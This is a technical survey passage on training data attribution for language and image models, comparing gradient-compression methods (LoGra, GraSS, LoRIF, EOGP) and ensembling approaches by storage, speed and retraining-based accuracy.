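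This figure leaves out the time to build the gradient store. At the reported rates, scoring 256 queries against the whole dataset would take 11,300 GPU-hours with EK-FAC and less than two with LoGra, but LoGra must first compute and save the projected gradients, which takes about 59 hours. With that time included, LoGra is about 185 times faster for a single batch of 256 queries, and only users with many batches get close to the full speedup. The EK-FAC baseline could also be stronger. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *LoRIF* that Grosse and colleagues compressed their query gradients to rank 32 to fit more of them in memory, which would let EK-FAC score more queries in each pass.

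The store takes up 3.5 TB. That is 3.5 KB per token of training text, or nearly a thousand times the size of the text. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would need about 52 petabytes.

LoGra assumes that 64 random combinations of the activations and 64 of the output gradients are enough to tell examples apart. As with any factored projection, the general guarantee needs a total dimension that grows as 1/ε⁴. Li and colleagues found on GPT-2 that enlarging the projection raised the LDS substantially. But a larger projection also means more data to load, and they found that LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading stored gradients from disk. The curvature matrix also grows with the square of the dimension. Reducing each side of a 768 × 3,072 layer only fourfold leaves about 147,000 coordinates, and the curvature matrix for that one layer would take more than 80 GB.

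### Keeping a random subset of the entries

A simpler way to shorten a gradient is to keep a random subset of its entries, the same ones for every example and query. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, call this dropout, and it is also commonly called a random mask. With this method, the curvature matrix is the corresponding block of the full one, and the resulting score is the influence function of a model in which only the selected parameters can change.

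Zhang and Amiri compute the full gradient before discarding most of it, and they acknowledge that this step remains a bottleneck. Liu and colleagues point out that linear layers can skip it, because each gradient entry is a sum over tokens of one activation times one output gradient, so the selected entries can be computed directly. For 4,096 entries and 512 tokens, this takes about 2 million multiplications, roughly 130 times fewer than LoGra.

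A mask works if influence is spread over enough parameters for a random sample of them to be representative. Suppose a training gradient and a query gradient are identical unit vectors with a million entries. If all the entries have the same size, any 4,096 of them give the correct dot product of 1 after rescaling. If only ten entries are nonzero, the mask has a 96% chance of missing all ten and giving a score of zero. A dense random projection to 4,096 dimensions would have a typical error of about 0.02 in either case.

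Zhang and Amiri prove a far smaller upper bound on error for a mask than for Gaussian projection, but this is not good evidence that masks are more accurate. Their bound on the error in the inverse is 2/λ plus another positive term. Replacing the inverse with zero has a smaller error than that, at most 1/λ, even though it gives every example a score of zero. The bound for Gaussian projection is also inflated because they leave out the usual 1/√m scaling of the random entries.

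Their retraining tests show masks doing about as well as other methods, but the tests could hardly have detected a moderate difference. For a ResNet-9 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they removed the 35% of images that each method ranked highest:

| Ranking method | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random order | 74.1% |
| Gradient dot product | 65.5% |
| LoGra | 64.3% |
| Gaussian projection | 63.3% |
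| Random mask | 62.3% |

The test set had only 256 images, so the gap between the mask and Gaussian projection is two or three images per run. Even the plain dot product, which uses no curvature, came within about eight images of the mask. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger language model, removing the top 40% raised perplexity from 25.23 to 26.80 with the mask and 26.79 with LoGra. But removing a random 40% raised it to 26.49.

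The mask has a clearer advantage in speed. It compressed all of GPT-2's gradients in 10 seconds, while a fast structured projection took 454 seconds. In a test of finding mislabelled sentences, though, results from masks with only two entries varied much more between random draws than results from Gaussian projection. With eight or more entries, the two methods were about equally stable.

### Mixing the entries first

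Structured transforms avoid the weakness of masks by mixing the entries before discarding any. A typical one flips the sign of each entry at random and then applies a Walsh–Hadamard transform, which replaces the entries with sums and differences of all of them. If a gradient has a single nonzero entry among a million, the transform spreads it into entries of equal size, so it is safe to keep only some of them. The random signs are needed because the transform alone would concentrate some evenly spread gradients in a few entries.

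For a gradient with p entries, the transform takes about p log₂ p additions and needs no stored matrix. The original version, the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, finishes with a sparse random matrix. Schioppa found that looking up the positions of the matrix's nonzero entries made the transform very slow on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, so he replaced this step with operations that need no lookups. On GPT-2, this reduced the time per gradient from about 9 seconds to 0.09 seconds. On a GPU, it saved almost no time but reduced peak memory from 6.9 to 2.9 GB.

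Three of his variants show a trade-off between computation and storage:

| Variant | Time per gradient (GPU) | Dimensions for a correlation of 0.95 | Dimensions for a correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hadamard transforms (AFFD) | 205 ms | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| One Hadamard transform (AFJL) | 116 ms | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Kronecker product of small random rotations (QK) | 82 ms | 16,384 | 131,072 |

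The correlations are between the projected and exact dot products. The fastest variant needs 16 times as much storage as the slowest to reach the same correlation, so it is a poor choice if one computes each gradient once and stores it for years. The increase in dimensions needed to raise the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 fits the usual error formula. If the error variance falls as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, m should grow by a factor of about 5.3, which rounds up to 8 when dimensions are powers of two.

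These results measure only how faithfully projection preserves dot products. Schioppa did not test scores that use an inverse curvature matrix, and did not retrain any models to measure attribution accuracy. He argues correctly that methods like TRAK rely on accurate dot products, but these don't guarantee accurate scores once the method inverts a projected matrix.

Structured transforms don't require an assumption about where in the gradient the influence lies. However, they take the full gradient as input, so they save memory on the projection matrix but not on the gradient.

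### GraSS: a mask followed by a sparse projection

*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in the opposite order. It first applies a mask that keeps m′ entries, several times the final dimension m, and then reduces those to m with a sparse random projection.

The sparse projection multiplies each entry by a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen output position. For example, if the gradient is (3, 0, −1, 2), the output positions are 1, 2, 2, 1 and the signs are +, −, +, −, then the first output is 3 − 2 = 1 and the second is −1. This takes one addition per nonzero entry regardless of m, so once the gradient entries are available, the computation GraSS requires is proportional to m′ rather than to the size of the model. Collisions between important entries do some harm but are rare. If ten large entries are sent to 4,096 positions, the chance that any two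 share a position is about 1%.

Hu, Melkonian and colleagues point out that a single example's gradient often contains many zeros. The ReLU activation function, for instance, sets negative values to zero, which gives the corresponding weights zero gradient. Skipping these zeros makes the sparse projection even faster. But GPT-2 and Llama use smooth activation functions that rarely produce exact zeros, so for these models most of the saving has to come from the mask.

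The GraSS paper tested its method inside TRAK with ten models. On CIFAR-2 with m = 8,192 and m′ = 32,768, GraSS compressed the gradients about 200 times faster than the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, and the LDS fell from 0.475 with the transform to 0.455 with GraSS. On a transformer trained on piano music, GraSS was about 100 times faster, but the LDS fell from 0.401 to 0.341.

The piano model is also the clearest case of a mask failing. Keeping 8,192 of its 13.3 million gradient entries, with no projection afterwards, gave an LDS of only 0.147, compared with 0.424 for the same mask size on CIFAR-2. GraSS did much better on the piano model because its mask kept 524,288 entries, but its projection cannot recover entries the mask drops. In the example with ten nonzero entries among a million, a mask that keeps 32,768 entries misses all ten 72% of the time.

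Replacing the random mask with one chosen to preserve dot products on the training data raised the piano LDS only from 0.147 to 0.159. This small gain is weak support for the idea that a few identifiable parameters carry most of the influence. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues say there is not yet a good theory of why random masks work as well as they do elsewhere.

For linear layers, the factored version of GraSS masks the activations and output gradients separately. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, it keeps 128 entries of each, forms a 128 × 128 gradient from them, and projects the resulting 16,384 entries down to 4,096. On GPT-2 this took 6 seconds, compared with 22 for LoGra and 137 for a simpler alternative that replaces LoGra's Gaussian matrices with sparse projections. Sparse projections with only 64 outputs are inefficient on a GPU because many threads write to the same positions at once.

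On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the factored version compressed about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. But overall throughput for computing, compressing and saving gradients rose only from about 7,400 to 8,700 tokens per second. Compression accounted for roughly a quarter of LoGra's total time, so even instant compression would have increased overall throughput by less than 40%. At this scale, the forward and backward passes take the most time, and LoGra had already saved most of the time that a better projection could save.

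### Cost and accuracy side by side

The first two columns of numbers below are for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer and a 512-token sequence. The first counts the arithmetic operations needed once the activations and output gradients are available, and the second counts the random values that define the projection. All the methods store 4,096 numbers per example for this layer, or about 8 KB in half precision.

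The LDS values come from Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, who used 50 half-size subsets in each setting. They chose each method's damping by its LDS on a tenth of the queries, so reaching these values takes some retraining. They compressed the whole gradient to m = 8,192 coordinates for the image and music models. For GPT-2, they compressed each layer's gradient to 4,096 coordinates, using the factored versions of the mask and GraSS. They did not run the dense projection on the image and music models because its matrix did not fit in memory, but on a small MNIST network it scored 0.435, compared with 0.432 for a random mask.

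The differences on GPT-2 are too small to rank the methods. The operation counts exaggerate the differences in speed, because GPUs are especially fast at the dense multiplications that LoGra uses. On GPT-2, LoGra took about four times as long as the mask, not 130 times.

| Method | Operations per example | Random values in the projection | LDS, CIFAR-2 | LDS, piano music | LDS, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
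| Dense projection | 77 billion | 69 billion | – | – | – |
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform | 9 billion | about 17 million | 0.475 | 0.401 | – |
| Sparse projection alone | 8.6 billion | about 34 million | 0.475 | 0.386 | – |
| LoGra, random | 270 million | 524,000 | – | – | 0.234 |
| GraSS, random mask | 8.4 million | about 33,000 | 0.455 | 0.341 | 0.236 |
| Random mask alone | 2.1 million | 128 | 0.424 | 0.147 | 0.239 |

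## Choosing the retained directions from the data and storing fewer bits

GraSS, random masks, and LoGra with random projections all select what to keep independently of the gradients, and they usually store each number in 16 bits. Learning the directions from the training gradients and using fewer bits per coordinate can fit more useful information in the same space.

Random projections need many coordinates, between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Directions learned from the data can need far fewer, but learning them requires a first pass over a sample of gradients. If every training gradient lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace, 50 learned coordinates would preserve their dot products with any query exactly, while a random projection to 50 dimensions would typically change the dot product of two unit vectors by about 0.14.

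The PCA version of LoGra already learns its directions, but Choe and colleagues did not show that these were the best ones to keep.

### The best linear summary of a fixed size

Heo and colleagues worked out which m numbers to store per example when the future queries are unknown. They start by splitting the inverse in the influence function evenly between the two gradients:

t = (F + λI)^(−1/2) g  and  q = (F + λI)^(−1/2) g'.

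Half-whitening divides a gradient's component along each eigenvector of the curvature matrix by √(λⱼ + λ), where λⱼ is the eigenvalue and λ is the damping term. This makes components along flat directions larger relative to those along steep ones. The influence score is then q·t, the dot product of the half-whitened query and training gradients.

The result covers every method that stores m linear combinations of a gradient's entries. The best such method takes the half-whitened gradient t and stores its coordinates along the top m principal components of the half-whitened training gradients. These components are the eigenvectors with the m largest eigenvalues of the average of ttᵀ over the training set.

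"Best" here means having the smallest worst-case squared error, averaged over the training examples. The worst case for a training example is the largest squared error in the score that any query could produce. Doubling a query gradient doubles the error in the score, so the definition allows only queries for which q has a length of at most 1.

To prove this, we write any linear method's estimate of the score as q·Rt, where R is a matrix of rank at most m. The error is then q·(t − Rt). Among queries of length 1, the error is largest when q points in the same direction as t − Rt, and it then equals the length of that vector. Averaging the squares of these worst errors over the training examples gives the mean squared error of reconstructing the half-whitened gradients from m numbers. PCA minimises this error, and the minimum is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

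Random projection followed by the inverse of the projected matrix is also a linear method of this kind, so it cannot do better than PCA with the same m by this measure.

The size of the advantage depends on damping. If F is the empirical Fisher, the eigenvalues of the average of ttᵀ are λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ), which add up to the effective dimension. For the earlier curvature matrix with 5,000 eigenvalues of 1/j² and λ = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 155. Keeping the top 155 components leaves 36% of the error from storing nothing, keeping 500 leaves 11%, and keeping 1,550 leaves 3%. Without damping, all the eigenvalues equal 1, so keeping any one direction reduces the error as much as keeping any other.

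### Rare examples in discarded directions

The criterion averages over training examples, so a method can score well and still lose a few examples completely. Suppose 10,000 training gradients all have length 1. Of these, 9,999 form 99 mutually orthogonal groups of 101 identical gradients, and the last gradient is orthogonal to all of them. Let F be the empirical Fisher and λ = 0.0001.

The half-whitened eigenvalue is 0.99 for each group's direction and 0.5 for the last gradient's. With m = 99, PCA keeps the groups and drops the last gradient, which leaves an error of only 0.5% of the total. But the last example then has a score of zero for every query, even though its exact influence score on a copy of itself is 5,000, compared with 98 for a member of a group. A random projection to 99 dimensions would also distort this example's score, but it would almost never map its gradient to zero.

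Indirect evidence suggests that language models rely on such directions for memorised text and rare facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 into components along K-FAC eigenvectors. They removed the flattest components and kept those that made up 60% of the total curvature. The model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. It kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source text. Accuracy barely changed on common facts but fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds.

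Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on a memorised passage curves sharply in certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over the dataset is nearly flat in each of them. They edited weights and did not compute attribution scores, so the experiment doesn't show that a PCA store fails on queries about memorised passages. But people often want attribution in order to find the source of a recited passage or an obscure fact. It would be sensible to test a store on these queries separately, since an average over ordinary queries could hide a failure.

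### LoRIF: two short vectors per layer

In LoRIF, Li and colleagues keep LoGra's random projections but compress each projected gradient further. For each layer, this gradient is a matrix with m_S rows and m_A columns. LoRIF approximates it by a sum of c outer products uvᵀ, which takes c(m_S + m_A) numbers instead of m_S·m_A. With c = 1, a 64 × 64 matrix takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The dot product of two gradients stored this way is (u·u')(v·v'), so scoring doesn't require rebuilding the matrices.

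LoRIF fits u and v separately for each example, so an unusual gradient gets its own directions. This also makes the compression nonlinear, so the optimality result does not apply to it.

The approximation relies on the gradient being a sum of outer products over tokens, many of which are similar. It is crude when c = 1. On GPT-2, one outer product captured 38% of the squared length of the projected gradients in attention layers and 30% in feed-forward layers, while four captured 68% and 49%. Even so, Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of storage, a larger projection with c = 1 worked better than a smaller projection with a higher c.

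A larger projection also needs a larger curvature matrix, so LoRIF keeps only its top r eigenvectors, found with a truncated singular value decomposition, and treats the remaining curvature as zero. The score becomes

(1/λ) [ g'·g − Σⱼ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)) g'ⱼ gⱼ ],  j = 1, …, r,

where g and g' are now the projected gradients and gⱼ and g'ⱼ are their components along eigenvector j. The formula starts from the plain dot product and subtracts most of what the steep directions contribute. For the GPT-2 layer whose full curvature matrix would take more than 80 GB, 4,096 eigenvectors take up 2.4 GB.

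This truncation approximates the curvature matrix but keeps the full gradients. In the case with 99 groups, keeping the top 99 eigenvectors of the curvature matrix would give the last example a self-influence of 1/λ = 10,000. This is twice the correct value, but the example would still rank first.

Li and colleagues measured LDS on GPT-2 with 232,585 training sequences from WikiText-103. They used 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each. The times are for scoring all 487 queries, and the GraSS rows use the factored version of GraSS with random masks.

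| Method | LDS | Gradient store | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | none | 20 hours |
| LoRIF without outer products, r = 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB | 26 minutes |
| LoRIF, c = 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGra | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, c = 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| GraSS | 0.097 | 16.6 GiB | – |
| LoRIF, c = 1, smaller projection | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 s |
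| LoGra | 0.137 | 36 GiB | 16 s |
| GraSS | 0.053 | 4.1 GiB | – |

At the two smaller sizes, LoRIF comes close to LoGra's LDS with about a ninth of the storage. The outer products cause most of its loss of accuracy. With 4,096 curvature eigenvectors and the full projected gradients, the LDS was 0.353. Replacing each gradient with a single outer product per layer lowered the LDS to 0.207 and reduced storage by a factor of nearly 140.

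Truncating the curvature seems to do little harm if r is large enough. The version with 16,384 eigenvectors and full projected gradients nearly matched EK-FAC. In a separate test with 1,024 training sequences, Li and colleagues deleted 50 examples one at a time and retrained with 50 seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF with c = 32 and 0.365 for LoGra.

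*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) stored 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024 and used only the last four transformer blocks. This made it possible to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Removing the 20% of examples whose gradients were most aligned with those of unsafe responses reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%.

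Reddy and colleagues dropped LoRIF's curvature term because they needed only a ranking. This reasoning is weak because curvature changes the ranking as well as the scale. In Li and colleagues' test, plain dot products of LoGra's projected gradients had an LDS of 0.058, and including the curvature raised it to 0.312. Reddy and colleagues' filter still worked, perhaps because removing a fifth of a dataset only requires scores that are roughly right for large groups of examples.

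### EOGP: from EK-FAC directions to single bits

Running PCA directly on the half-whitened gradients of a large model is impractical, so Heo and colleagues approximate it with EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection). EOGP compresses each linear layer's gradient separately, in three steps.

In its first step, EOGP uses EK-FAC to select the m′ eigenvectors with the largest corrected eigenvalues and divides each coordinate by √(λⱼ + λ). LoGra's PCA version keeps every combination of the two factors' top eigenvectors, including some very flat ones, whereas EOGP selects combinations individually. For OLMo 2, a family of open language models, Heo and colleagues set m′ to 262,144 per layer.

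The second step runs PCA on these m′ coordinates and keeps the top m components. EK-FAC ignores correlations between its coordinates, and PCA corrects for this within the retained subspace. On the gradients used to fit the PCA, its average reconstruction error is never larger than that of the top m EK-FAC directions.

For OLMo 2, Heo and colleagues fitted the PCA to 10,000 conversations, so its components are combinations of those conversations' gradients. A kind of example that occurs once in a million conversations has a 99% chance of being absent from the sample. If it is absent, the projection keeps only the part of its gradient that overlaps with the gradients of more common examples.

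The third step stores only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer, the average absolute value of the coordinates. For example, (0.9, −1.1, 1.0, −0.6) becomes 0.9 times (1, −1, 1, −1). The query keeps its full precision. For the query (1, −1, 1, 0), the exact score is 3.0 and the stored version gives 2.7.

Signs work well only if the coordinates have similar sizes. The vector (9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.2) has a scale of 2.35, so the last coordinate becomes −2.35, more than ten times too large. Half-whitening probably helps by making the coordinates more similar in size. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues compared one-bit scores with 16-bit scores for the same projection. The median correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.92 for EOGP and about 0.82 for LoRIF. From the smallest size to the largest, it fell from 0.60 to 0.09 for LoGra with random projections and from 0.75 to −0.36 for LoGra with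 PCA.

Even if the coordinates follow a normal distribution, storing only their signs and a scale preserves just 2/π, or 64%, of the squared length. But the same space holds nearly 16 times as many coordinates as it does with 16-bit storage. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one-bit EOGP matched the EK-FAC ranking better than 16-bit EOGP of the same total size.

### Retraining tests at equal storage

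Heo and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 and WikiText-2 at five sizes, from 12 to 1,536 KB per example. With 96 KB, EOGP had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, or about 1/420 of the uncompressed gradient, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC. Uncompressed EK-FAC did best. They also removed each method's top-ranked examples and retrained, and perplexity rose more with EOGP than with the other compression methods.

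The main comparison gives EOGP one bit per coordinate and the other methods 16, so part of EOGP's lead could come from using fewer bits. EOGP still led when the other methods used one bit, and in that setting the LDS of LoGra and GraSS even fell as the store grew. EOGP also led at the larger sizes when every method used 16 bits. Its choice of directions therefore helps independently of the quantisation, at least when the store can hold enough of them.

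The other methods might have performed better with different settings. Heo and colleagues wrote their own version of LoRIF and kept 256 curvature eigenvectors, while Li and colleagues used between 2,048 and 16,384 in their GPT-2 comparison. WikiText-2 has about one-fiftieth as many training sequences as WikiText-103, so fewer eigenvectors may be enough, but the difference could still matter. Heo and colleagues also set LoGra's damping by a fixed rule instead of tuning it, although LDS can depend heavily on damping. Neither choice seems likely to explain a sixteenfold difference in storage, but both make the exact factor uncertain.

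### Agreement with EK-FAC on larger models

For OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured only how well compressed scores matched the EK-FAC rankings. At every model size, EOGP matched them better than the other methods did with the same storage. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. On the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still improving at the largest storage sizes tested, so even the largest store did not fully reproduce the rankings.

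EOGP might have an unfair advantage here because it uses the same curvature approximation as the reference. To check, Heo and colleagues applied EK-FAC half-whitening to LoGra and GraSS before projection. EOGP still did much better than these modified versions on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the modified versions generally did worse than the originals. The shared curvature approximation therefore doesn't fully explain EOGP's lead.

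The evidence that agreement with EK-FAC indicates accuracy is its correlation with LDS on GPT-2, given earlier as 0.95 for the top 20 examples and 0.84 for the whole ranking. Nearly all the configurations behind these figures are the same five methods at five storage sizes. Larger stores tend to improve both LDS and agreement with EK-FAC, so part of the correlation probably reflects storage size. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that agreement can rank two methods with the same storage.

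These correlations also cannot show that EK-FAC predicts retraining at 32 billion parameters. A method with a better curvature estimate would score lower on this test because its rankings would differ from the reference rankings.

The test is also easier than searching a real corpus because each query had only 1,000 candidates. If compression errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest of 100 million about 5.7. Errors that rarely change the top 20 in the test could therefore push many unrelated examples above those 20 in a full-size store.

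### Storage for 100 million examples

The 32-billion-parameter model has 448 linear layers. With m = 2,048 per layer, EOGP stores 256 bytes of signs and a 2-byte scale for each layer, or 115.6 KB per example and 11.6 TB for 100 million examples. The uncompressed gradients would take 62.4 GB per example and 6.2 exabytes in total, about 540,000 times as much.

EOGP also needs a matrix for each layer that maps the m′ EK-FAC coordinates to the final m. With m′ = 262,144 and m = 2,048, each matrix takes 1.07 GB in half precision, and all 448 take 481 GB. They don't grow with the dataset, so they matter most for small stores:

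| | m = 256 | m = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 15.2 KB | 115.6 KB |
| 1 million examples | 15 GB | 116 GB |
| 100 million examples | 1.5 TB | 11.6 TB |
| Correction matrices | 60 GB | 481 GB |

For a fine-tuning dataset of about a million examples, the matrices take four times as much space as the compressed gradients. At 100 million examples, they add only about 4%. Like the matrices, the EK-FAC eigenvectors and half-whitening weights take up the same amount of space regardless of the number of examples. Heo and colleagues' variant, EOGP-R, replaces PCA with a random Hadamard transform, so it needs no correction matrices. It no longer chooses the optimal directions within the EK-FAC subspace, but it can use more coordinates per layer.

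Compression does not reduce the time needed to compute the gradients. On one B200 GPU, Heo and colleagues needed 0.247 seconds per example to build an EOGP store for the 32-billion-parameter model, slightly less than the 0.278 seconds for LoGra. At the EOGP rate, 100 million examples would take about 286 GPU-days.

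## Averaging over independently trained, partly retrained and perturbed models

LoGra, LoRIF and EOGP all compress the gradients of a single trained model. Scores from these gradients are noisy even without compression, because training the same network on the same data with another random seed produces a different model. Much of TRAK's accuracy comes from averaging over many models. But each extra model needs its own training run and gradient store, so several groups have looked for models to average over that require less compute or storage.

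### How much scores change between seeds

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s four times, changing only the random initialisation. They measured how well the training images' scores agreed between pairs of models, averaging over 200 test images, and repeated this with about 800 handwritten As and Bs.

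| Method | Rank correlation, digits | Overlap of the top tenth, digits | Rank correlation, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 19% | 0.004 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 26% | 0.004 |
| TracIn, summed over checkpoints | 0.830 | 56% | 0.937 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 59% | 0.909 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.867 | 55% | 0.824 |

The overlap expected by chance is 10%. Rank correlations for influence functions were also below 0.07 when only the order of the training data or only the batch size changed.

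The influence functions in this test used the exact inverse of the damped Hessian, so a poor approximation of the inverse cannot explain the disagreement. Small changes in the damping also changed the scores a lot, which suggests that flat directions are responsible. The inverse gives those directions the largest weights, while gradient dot products give them no extra weight, and the directions are unlikely to match between two training runs.

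Leave-one-out retraining does no better because deleting one of 1,000 easy images hardly changes the model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe the method as noisy rather than broken. The deletion shifts the distribution of models that training can produce, but too slightly to see without many runs.

Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard found that the gradient dot product and cosine, two of the most stable methods, were among the worst at finding poisoned training examples. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis-testing problem. Across three seeds, its scores varied 64% less, relative to their mean, than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data. This result is hard to interpret, because the scores of a method that always gave every example a 5 would not vary at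 all.

### What an average can gain

Suppose that each of M models gives scores with variance 1, that each model's scores have correlation r with the target, and that any two models' scores have correlation c with each other. The average of the M sets of scores then has covariance r with the target and variance (1 + (M − 1)c)/M. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation between the average and the target:

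r √( M / (1 + (M − 1)c) ).

As M grows, this approaches r/√c. Each value below is the factor by which averaging multiplies r. The values illustrate the formula and are not measurements.

| Correlation between models | 2 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| c = 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

Averaging two models whose errors have correlation c = 0.2 works as well as averaging an unlimited number with c = 0.6. Variants of one model that take little compute to produce tend to resemble each other, so their errors are similar, and averaging can't remove the part they share.

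An ensemble can also combine several variants from each of a few training runs. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between variants from the same run and 0.2 between models from different runs. Five runs with ten variants each multiply r by 1.86, while ten independent runs multiply it by 1.89. Adding more variants to the five runs would never raise r above what the ten independent runs give.

The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally similar. It also describes ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for LDS. For LDS, c is the correlation between two models' predictions for random subsets, not between their scores for single examples.

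Even so, the formula fits TRAK's results well. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five. These values imply that c is about 0.03, and the formula then predicts 0.48 for 100 models. Park and colleagues measured 0.50 to 0.52. Such a low c means that two TRAK models, which differ in seed, training subset and random projection, have very little in common, which is why averaging helps so much. TracIn's scores agree much better between seeds, so averaging has less noise to remove, which fits TracIn's low LDS even with 100 models.

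### Shorter and fewer training runs

Park and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the training time of an ensemble on CIFAR-10. One was to stop every run early. With 100 models and a projection dimension of 1,000, the LDS was 0.308 after the full 25 epochs of training. Stopping after 15 epochs lowered it only to 0.293, and stopping after ten lowered it to 0.265. With five epochs it was 0.204, and with a single epoch 0.100.

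Models trained for ten epochs reach 86% of the LDS of fully trained models in 40% of the training time. But the experiment did not compare 100 ten-epoch models with 40 fully trained ones, which take the same total time to train.

The other way was to take several checkpoints from the end of each run. With 100 checkpoints and a projection dimension of 4,000, the LDS was 0.355 when the checkpoints came from 100 separate runs, 0.350 from ten runs, 0.340 from six and 0.329 from five. Using five runs instead of 100 cuts training to a twentieth and lowers the LDS by only 7%, but one still has to compute and store gradients for all 100 checkpoints.

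Merging the models before computing the scores could save that storage, but it gave a much lower LDS when Park and colleagues tried it. They averaged the matrices of gradient dot products over the models and applied the TRAK formula once to the result. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.120, compared with 0.499 when they computed each model's scores separately and then averaged them. Part of the reason may be that averaging before taking an inverse gives a different result from averaging afterward. If a direction has curvature 1 in one model and 0.01 in another, the average of the two inverses is 50.5, but the inverse of the average curvature is about 2.

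### Dropout masks and new projections

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, leave it on after training. They train a few models, draw several random masks for each, and compute TRAK scores for every masked version as if it were a separate model. Each mask switches off 10% of the units in the layers that use dropout. The masked versions need no further training, and only the original models' parameters have to be stored.

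The tests of dropout masks covered simple networks for MNIST and CIFAR-2, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2, and a transformer trained on piano music. In all four settings, LDS rose with the number of masks when the number of training runs was fixed. On the image tasks, five training runs with masks reached a higher LDS than 25 independent models, and on the piano music, one run with masks reached a higher LDS than ten independent models. The method also worked with influence functions and gradient dot products, where one model with masks matched ten independent ones, but those tests used only MNIST.

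TRAK draws a new random projection for each model, so using 25 dropout masks also means averaging over 25 projections, which accounts for part of the gain. Deng and colleagues separated the two effects on MNIST by repeating the projection with dropout switched off, using a projection dimension of 2,048.

| Training runs | One projection per run | 10 new projections | 25 new projections | 10 dropout masks | 25 dropout masks |
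|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.210 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.335 | 0.351 | 0.399 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.398 | 0.413 | 0.457 | 0.502 |

With one training run, ten new projections account for about 70% of the improvement from ten dropout masks. Beyond that, more projections alone add almost nothing, while more masks continue to help. The comparison with independent models is therefore biased toward dropout, because each independent model got only one projection. Three independent models with ten projections per model reach 0.335, which is higher than the score for one model with 25 masks.

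The value of c implied by the averaging formula roughly measures how similar the models in each kind of ensemble are. Based on the first row, c is about 0.27 for two new projections of the same model and between 0.11 and 0.16 for two dropout masks. Down the first column, LDS grows almost exactly as the square root of the number of runs, so c is close to zero for independent models.

Deng and colleagues also averaged over checkpoints from a single MNIST run and got an LDS of 0.170 with three checkpoints and 0.188 with five. These values again imply a c of about 0.27. If each checkpoint had its own projection, as in the standard TRAK algorithm, the gain is no larger than one would expect from new projections of the final model, so using different checkpoints from one run may add very little.

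Repeated projection is an attractive first step because it needs no new models or gradients. Ten projections to 2,048 dimensions take up as much space as one projection to 20,480, but the single larger projection would need explicit damping because its dimension exceeds the number of training gradients, which is only 5,000.

### A cheaper variant, and where the savings stop

In TRAK's formula, the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, needs only a forward pass, while the other terms need gradients. Deng and colleagues' forward-only variant averages 1 − p over all the masked versions but takes the gradient terms from the original models. It reached a similar LDS in about half the time, not counting training, but used more memory because the program caches intermediate results. For five MNIST models with 25 masks each, peak usage rose from 342 MB to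 4.8 GB.

Deng and colleagues report space savings of 80% or more, but they count only model parameters. The stored gradients can take up much more space. Projecting the gradients of 5,000 examples to 2,048 dimensions gives about 10 million numbers per masked version, while the MNIST network has only 110,000 parameters. Saving the projected gradients for later queries requires a separate set for each mask, so one model with 25 masks needs five times as much gradient storage as five independent models.

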